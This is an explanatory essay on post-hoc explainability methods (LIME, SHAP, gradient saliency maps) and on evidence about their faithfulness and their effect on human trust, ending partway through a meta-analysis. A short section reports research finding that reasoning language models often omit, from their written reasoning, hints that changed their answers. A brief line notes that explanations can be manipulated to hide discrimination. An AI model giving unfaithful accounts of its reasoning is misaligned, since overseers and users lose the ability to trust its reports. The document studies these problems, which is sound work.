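# The claim that post-hoc explanations make black-box AI models transparent and trustworthy

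## What was promised, and how do post-hoc explanations work?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model has finished training. The two best-known procedures are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both take one output of a model, such as a loan refusal or the label on a photograph, and return a list of input features with a number showing how much each contributed to the result. This list is called a feature attribution. For images, it is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. These tools belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI), and a popular claim is that such explanations make opaque models transparent and trustworthy.

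A model is called a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow, as deep neural networks tend to be, or if its owner keeps it secret. This distinction comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who gives COMPAS as an example of a secret model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. If the owner of a secret model published it, people might be able to understand it without an explanation tool.

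An interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is built so that people can follow its own calculation. Rudin gives no all-purpose definition, because what counts as followable depends on the field. Usually, the designer has restricted the model's form by keeping it short or by requiring that the predicted risk never falls as some variable rises. A post-hoc explanation, on Rudin's account, is a second model, usually called a surrogate model, that is supposed to replicate most of what the black box does. The two models can differ, and faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the black box computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse.

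### The broad claim, and two meanings of trust

Companies that sell AI software make the claim in its broad form. IBM's web page *What is explainable AI?* (2023, last updated February 2026) defines the field as a body of techniques that "allows human users to comprehend and trust the results" of machine-learning algorithms. IBM also tells its customers to monitor their models and not to trust them blindly, but its definition presents comprehension and trust together, as though trust followed automatically from comprehension.

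In many studies, researchers have also assumed, openly or tacitly, that explaining a system raises trust in it, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust. Kästner and colleagues named this idea the explainability-trust hypothesis in 2021.

"Trust" can refer to a person's attitude or to a property of the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls the attitude trust and the property trustworthiness, which is the model's ability to keep to a stated standard, or "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. People can trust a bad model and distrust a good one. The paper calls trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and its proposed test is to change how well the model performs and see whether trust changes too. If a user trusts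 a model because its interface looks polished, that trust will persist even when the predictions get much worse, so it is unwarranted even if the model is good.

By this standard, raising trust is not an achievement in itself. Jacovi and colleagues therefore expand the field's goal to include raising distrust in models that deserve it. They also set two conditions for an explanation of a model's reasoning to produce warranted trust. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already has grounds to consider sensible. A layperson can understand a small decision tree for a specialist medical task without knowing what sensible reasoning about the task looks like, in which case only the first condition is met. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition even if the user likes it.

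They also describe a case in which an explanation would help. A model answers a yes-or-no question about loan applicants correctly only half the time, but it does much better on some groups of applicants than on others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't make the model more accurate, but the loan officer can now see when to rely on it.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set a goal that was more carefully worded than the popular claim. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (August 10, 2016), asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These users were people who depend on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who must choose which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and which to discard as false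 alarms.

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define appropriate trust as the user's ability to know when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, program manager David Gunning (2016) listed the questions that users of AI could not yet answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" DARPA also planned to measure whether explanations changed how well people did their tasks, and it acknowledged in the call that the effect could be negative.

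The call sketched three routes to this goal, with the warning that none of the existing examples was a complete solution:

- **Deep explanation** meant altering deep-learning systems so that they learn features people can recognize, or training a second network to put the first one's decisions into words.
- **Interpretable models** meant learning models with a more readable structure from the start. One of DARPA's examples was Bayesian Rule Lists, from a paper that Rudin co-wrote.
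- **Model induction** meant experimenting with any given model as a black box "to infer an approximate, explainable model" of it. DARPA's example was LIME.

Only one of the DARPA program's three approaches fits the common summary that the agency set out to make black boxes trustworthy by explaining them from outside. DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems, and Gunning and Aha's overview labels only two of them, at Charles River Analytics and Rutgers University, as model induction. That count somewhat understates the interest in after-the-fact explanation. For example, the Berkeley team trained additional networks to produce post-hoc explanations, and a team at Texas A&M used simple models to mimic deep ones. But the program also included inherently interpretable models, the alternative that critics of post-hoc explanation recommend.

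One passage in the call does look careless in hindsight. Under model induction, DARPA suggested that richer techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, but such explanations are easy to produce and need not be true.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, because it only needs to send in inputs and read the outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates LIME with a model that predicts flu. LIME shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, and the doctor can compare this with medical knowledge.

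To explain one output, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It describes the input as a row of switches, all of them on. For a text there is one switch per word, and for a photograph one per patch of similar pixels. The black box itself may work on something far less readable, such as numerical encodings of words.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by turning random switches off, which deletes words or grays out patches.
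3. It runs the black box on every copy and records what comes out.
4. It gives each copy a weight, high if the copy is close to the original and low if it is far away.
5. It fits a small linear model to these results. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimization:

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

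Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the black box, and $G$ is the family of simple models from which LIME picks its explanation $g$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighborhood of $x$, and $\pi_x$ defines that neighborhood. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the $g$ with the lowest total, so the formula trades accuracy of imitation against ease of reading. In the version that the paper tests, the imitation error is a weighted sum of squares:

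$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each altered copy appears twice, as $z$ in the form the black box takes and as $z'$ in the form of switches. $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight drops as copies get further from the original. The penalty $\Omega$ acts as a hard cap because it is zero for a linear model with at most $K$ features and infinite for anything longer. Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

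These formulas do not include the correct answer. LIME imitates the black box, including its mistakes, and cannot distinguish them from its successes. It therefore cannot measure accuracy, although IBM presents it on its page as the most popular technique for determining "prediction accuracy." Any judgment of the model has to come from the person reading the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that it is "often impossible for an explanation to be completely faithful" unless it describes the whole model. They asked instead for local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches the model's behavior near the input being explained. They noted that features that matter there may not matter elsewhere, and vice versa. Even local fidelity can be impossible. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, an explanation that selects patches of the image can't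 express that, since the tone is in every patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well $g$ fits the altered copies and showing the user that estimate along with the explanation.

According to the paper's abstract, understanding a model can help "transform an untrustworthy model or prediction into a trustworthy one." This sounds like the popular claim, but in the body of the paper it means finding and repairing a fault, such as leaked data. In a medical dataset cited in the paper, the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis, so a model could score well in testing by reading the ID and then be useless on new patients. An explanation that lists "patient ID" exposes the leak, which can then be removed before the model is trained again.

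The paper that introduced LIME gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism." It got 94 percent right on test messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host," which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent. The explanation was useful because it gave people reason to distrust the classifier, but making the classifier more trustworthy still required cleaning the data and retraining it.

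The paper is less firm about this elsewhere. An image network ranked "electric guitar" first for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier even though the top answer is wrong, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably. They may be right, but their argument is based on one picture.

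"Why Should I Trust You?" distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Because one explanation is weak evidence about a whole model, the paper adds a procedure called SP-LIME, which picks a small set of explained examples for the user to review. SP-LIME scores each feature by its importance across many explanations, then adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one whose features not yet covered have the highest total importance. This is meant to keep the user from reading several explanations that make the same point.

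### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP with a promise close to DARPA's, that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust." They also conceded, in line with Rudin's view, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and that only complex models need a simpler stand-in. SHAP's stand-in has the same form as LIME's, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present, but SHAP uses a different rule to choose the numbers.

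The rule comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the calculation in terms of orderings. Let the features enter one after another, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ comes in. Do this for every possible order of entry and take the average. That average is the feature's Shapley value:

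$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The difference in brackets is what $i$ adds to that group. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ enter before $i$.

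Lundberg and Lee single out three properties of the result:

- **Local accuracy:** the numbers and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output for this input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes more than before, or the same, whatever other features are present, then its number does not go down.

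Lundberg and Lee, whose paper has been cited more than 29,000 times, stated that only one set of numbers has all three properties. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal. In a University of Amsterdam thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample and shows that a fourth property, symmetry, is necessary. Symmetry requires that two features with the same contribution to every group get the same number. Lundberg and Lee had thought it redundant. The Shapley formula does satisfy symmetry, so the correction changes the argument for SHAP's numbers but not the numbers themselves.

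Calculating $v(S)$ poses a more practical difficulty. Most models cannot accept an input with blanks in it, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in $S$. This is hard to compute exactly, so in practice they approximate it, for instance by assuming that the features are independent and filling the blanks with values from the training data. The choice affects which features get credit. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the exact definition can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one that the model uses, while filling in the blanks independently never does this. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) takes its title from the fact that one model and one input can have several Shapley values, depending on the setup.

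The number of groups is also a problem, since twenty features already form more than a million. Lundberg and Lee addressed this by adapting LIME. They proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the complexity penalty is dropped and the weights $\pi_x$ are set by a particular formula, which favors copies with nearly all their switches on or nearly all off. This version, Kernel SHAP, can estimate the values from a sample of copies. LIME's own weights are chosen by judgment, and explanations that use them can lose local accuracy or consistency.

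Two small models, $f = 10ab$ and $g = 5a + 5b$, show what the numbers mean. Each has two features, and we explain its output at $a = b = 1$, setting any absent feature to 0.

| Features present | Output of $f = 10ab$ | Output of $g = 5a + 5b$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only $a$ | 0 | 5 |
| only $b$ | 0 | 5 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

The two features can enter in either order. In $f$, feature $a$ adds nothing if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. In $g$, it adds 5 in either order, so its value is also 5. The same holds for $b$. The two models therefore get identical explanations, and in both cases the values add up to the output of 10, as local accuracy requires. But removing $a$ lowers $f$ from 10 to 0 and $g$ only from 10 to 5. Someone who takes the Shapley value to be the drop in output from removing $a$ would be right about $g$ but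 would predict only half the drop in $f$.

The arithmetic is correct, but a Shapley value is an average over orderings, and averaging hides the fact that $f$ needs both features at once. Handling absent features differently would not fix this in general; Kumar and colleagues trace some of the problems with Shapley values to the axioms themselves. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar case, the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ with three independent features that average zero. When all three equal 1, they receive equal shares, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ has double the effect of changing $X_1$. Equal shares make sense as a record of how much each feature contributed to the change in the prediction, but they are misleading as a description of how the model behaves.

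## Do the explanations describe what the model computes?

Anyone can check an explanation of a two-feature model by hand, but a real black box is too big for that, so there is usually no correct explanation to compare with the one that LIME or SHAP produces. People tend to judge instead whether the explanation looks sensible. That measures its plausibility, and a list of words or a highlighted picture can look sensible for reasons unrelated to the model.

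Researchers often measure faithfulness by deleting parts of the input. One such test, called sufficiency, checks whether a model makes the same prediction when it sees only the words that SHAP ranks highest. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied this test to LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, after training it to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had allegedly violated. One version was trained normally, and another with an added penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. The two predicted equally well, but in all five training runs SHAP's top-ranked words were worse at reproducing the second version's predictions. A penalty based on shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP's faithfulness therefore depended on details of training that can't be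 seen in accuracy figures.

Deletion has its own weakness, because a court judgment with most of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may be due to the unusual input.

### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map. An image network gives each class a score, and the gradient map shows how much a small change in each pixel would change that score:

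$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $S$ is the score of the class in question. Backpropagation finds these values by starting from the score and working backwards through the network's layers to the pixels. Guided Backpropagation does the same calculation but also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU, a common network unit that passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero. Yona and Greenfeld point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the resulting maps look better but are not better in any clear sense.

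Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random values and checking whether the maps changed. A map that describes what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random values. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input until no trained weights remained, making new maps as they went. The networks included Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller ones that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

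For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorize the labels, so it got more than 95 percent of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. They compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the maps stayed the same after that, they could not explain anything about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

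Gradient maps and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM takes the gradient with respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights, and they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant after the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed. GradCAM's result was weaker on one of the paper's similarity measures, where its maps for the photograph classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

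The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. This method compares the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, and adds up gradients along the straight path from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

After several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But the signs, which separate pixels that counted for the class from pixels that counted against it, became scrambled almost immediately. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero. The factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ helps explain why the outline stayed visible. With a black baseline, this factor is just the image, so the image appears in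 the map whatever the network does. An analyst judging by eye could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector on the same pictures. It finds sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, most of all those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Objects have edges, so a procedure that traces edges will seem to show a network picking out the object.

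Yona and Greenfeld replied that the failures may come from the choice of images. Images in the standard datasets usually show a single object in the middle. Even an untrained network can respond to the object's shape, so correct maps for the trained and untrained networks might both highlight the object. In that case, the similarity between the maps would not be evidence against the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. One task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object that belonged to a certain group of five classes. It reached about 77 percent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Another task added a rectangle or circle to some pictures of handwritten digits. One network learned to identify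 the digit and another learned to identify the added shape, each with 99 percent accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network needed. Ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did well.

This is a good reason not to dismiss Guided Backpropagation on the random-weights test alone. But it doesn't remove all doubt about the method, because Yona and Greenfeld did not repeat the shuffled-labels test, and their evidence is mainly example maps that readers have to compare by eye. They also accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it.

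They also have a more general worry, that the tests are too easy to pass. Suppose a procedure used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and drew dots at the positions it produced. The maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, so the procedure would pass both tests while explaining nothing. Passing therefore shows only that the map depends on the network somehow, although failing on a suitable task is still evidence against a method.

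A map can also depend on the network in the right way and still leave out most of what a person wants to know. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute," and they look essentially the same. Both show where the network is getting its information, but not what it does with it. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which Rudin considers misleading because readers can't see that the map for a wrong label would look the same. A network that was always wrong could also produce identical maps for every class.

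### What SHAP does with a missing feature

SHAP is calculated from the model's outputs, so its explanations are less likely to be completely unrelated to the model. Its weak point is how it handles missing features. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses conditional expectations, which average over the cases that match the known features, but the usual approximation assumes the features are independent.

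Consider a model that never uses its second feature:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Suppose that the two features are always equal in the data, as a person's height in centimeters and in inches would be after standardization. Their mean is 0, and both are currently 1. The model's expected output is then:

| Features known | Conditional expectations | Features treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
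| only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| only $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. With conditional expectations, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever feature enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though the model never uses $x_2$. If we treat the features as independent, $x_1$ always adds 1 and $x_2$ always adds 0, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0.

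Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a version of this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that the shortcut is right and the official definition is wrong. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find the effect of an input, one should set it to a value and leave the others with their usual distribution. Observing $x_2 = 1$ is informative about $x_1$, but setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$. On this view, attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately make it worse.

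Others have defended conditional expectations, including Aas, Jullum and Løland in work on risk management cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods. They object that treating features as independent means running the model on combinations that never occur, such as someone who is tall in centimeters and short in inches. A model's output for such a person may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey think the two versions answer different questions, one about changing an input and the other about what an observed value predicts. On the narrower question of what the model computes, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a feature the model never reads can't have affected its calculation.

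The problem also arises with real data. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version of SHAP also gave credit to the seven features the model ignored, including sex, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on sex. The paper also reports that if every value in the data is unique, any one feature identifies the patient, so all ten features receive equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data is enough to cause this.

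Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* that people can deliberately fool LIME and SHAP, and can make a model's explanations hide discrimination.

Even after the question of independence is settled, the explanation depends on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe a model that multiplies two features, both currently 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, each feature gets a credit of 1/2. If the baseline is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. Neither answer is wrong, but a person who sees only the credits can't tell which baseline produced them.

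### The impossibility theorems

Choosing the baseline carefully does not remove the difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the journal PNAS, proved a limit for every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. This is essentially what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
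- **Linearity:** if one model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of their explanations.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that the black box belongs to a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves may be no better than guessing at random.

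Suppose that a lender's model has a single feature, an applicant's income $x$ on some scale, and is either $f(x) = x$ or $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. The baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, so completeness requires both to give income an attribution of 1. But if the income rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88, so the attribution doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help or hurt the applicant. Completeness depends only on the total change from the baseline, which a flexible model can produce in many ways.

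SHAP has the properties that the theorems consider, but the theorems show that these properties do not guarantee reliable explanations. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize the theorems as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which understates the problem for SHAP.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, not that they always do. If the applicant knew that the model was a straight line, they could work out its slope from an attribution of 1. The theorems also don't cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, which in this example would correctly be positive for $f$ and negative for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a higher income would do better to have the lender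 run the model with one.

### A test with a known answer

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often explanations go wrong, which a theorem about what can go wrong doesn't show. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, they applied SHAP and LIME to an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions from individual features and selected pairs. Its exact feature importances can be read from the model itself. The task was to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 people in a 2022 US health survey.

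The researchers compared each tool's ranking of the features with the true ranking, using Kendall's $\tau$. $\tau$ is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. The last column below converts $\tau$ into the approximate share of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties.

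| Tool and number of explanation samples | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number tested | about 0.626 | 81% |

KernelSHAP did fairly well with enough samples. LIME's result is more worrying because extra samples didn't help. LIME's ten most important features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true ten, meaning that 45 percent of the distinct features across the two lists appeared on both. That is about six shared features, so LIME got about four of the top ten wrong, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe it as roughly half.

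They also report a $\tau$ of 0.884 for TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. That figure is harder to interpret because they ran TreeSHAP on XGBoost, a different model, and compared the result with the boosting machine's importances. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the two models.

The study covers one medical screening task and tests global rankings, which describe the model's behavior across many people. LIME is designed to explain one output at a time, so a poor global ranking doesn't show how wrong its explanation for a particular patient would be. Part of the gap could also come from differing definitions, because the boosting machine has separate terms for the joint effects of two features, whereas SHAP divides those effects between the features. Still, neither tool fully recovered the model's ranking, even under the favorable condition of a model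 simple enough to read directly.

### Language models' accounts of their own answers

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these can be unfaithful too. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025 and the hints were artificial, so the rates may be different for newer models in ordinary use. Brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because the reasoning that left out the hint was longer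 on average than the reasoning that mentioned it.

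## Do explanations help people know when to trust a model?

A faithful explanation is of little use to a doctor or loan officer if it doesn't change their decisions. People show what DARPA called appropriate trust when they accept a model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Following a wrong output is overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls this the most frequent kind of error in experiments where people make decisions with AI.

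### LIME's own experiments

The best evidence for the tools comes from the paper that introduced LIME. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

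| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students trusted the bad model less after seeing the explanations, as they should have. But no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The model's two errors were also strong hints that it relied on snow, and 12 students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation. Since the students judged only a bad model, we also don't know whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one.

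Two other experiments used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and had no training in machine learning. In the first experiment, they compared this classifier with a version trained on cleaned data. The cleaned version scored 88.6 percent on test messages from the same collection, which was lower than the original, but it beat the original on the new web pages with 69.0 percent. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the wrong one. Participants saw explanations from both, side by side, for at most six messages, and said which would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned version, especially when SP-LIME had chosen the examples.

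In the second experiment, people repaired the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people started, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately on each person's choices. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those 50, which produced 250. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work on average and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants didn't know those pages existed.

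The first newsgroup experiment compared LIME with a simpler explanation method but had no group without explanations. In all three experiments, the flaw was easy to recognize once the explanation pointed to it.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes tests in which researchers planted misleading cues in training data. Explanations could reveal a model's reliance on a visible cue if the person already knew what to look for, but they did not reliably reveal an unknown one. The researchers also ran a study with practitioners, told half of them about the possible cues in advance, and concluded that the tools were unreliable for finding unknown cues. In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues and proposes a way to score how well each method does it. People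 most need a tool for unknown flaws, because someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on snow can simply test it on pictures of huskies in snow.

### A randomized study of clinicians

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger and better-controlled test in the medical journal JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

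Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. They then judged six patients using AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw saliency heat maps laid over the X-rays. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0 percent, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
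|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish whether the maps helped. Even a benefit of 7.2 points, the top of the interval, would undo less than two-thirds of the damage from the biased models. The maps' apparent benefit with the standard model is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for +2.9 and +4.4 overlap widely.

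The researchers left the bias visible. In one case, they trained a model to predict age and presented it as a model for pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heat map highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. Accuracy dropped mainly because specificity fell, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

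A heat map may fail to reveal such a bias partly because a clinician who sees highlighted collarbones still has to understand that the colors mark what drove the prediction, notice that collarbones have little to do with pneumonia, and then disregard the prediction.

Other biases may not show up on a map. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model trained on data in which women are underdiagnosed with heart failure. The model could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. It might then highlight the heart, as a good model would, and still underestimate the risk for women. All this assumes that the map is faithful, which some saliency maps are not.

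The clinicians also had a harder task than the students in the wolf and husky experiment. The students knew some machine learning, and the researchers asked them directly whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. The clinicians had to diagnose patients and judged the model only as part of that task. But they were answering a web survey and were younger than average for their professions, so clinicians in a hospital may behave differently.

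### What the pooled studies show

Explanations tend to go with somewhat higher trust, which supports the popular claim in one narrow sense. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Squaring that figure shows that explainability accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the correlation doesn't show whether the models deserved that trust.

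Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at accuracy instead. The analysis covers 27 articles about classification tasks, in which every decision is either right or wrong, and most of the explanations in them were post-hoc. Haag expresses each result as a standardized mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score with explained AI} - \text{average score in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

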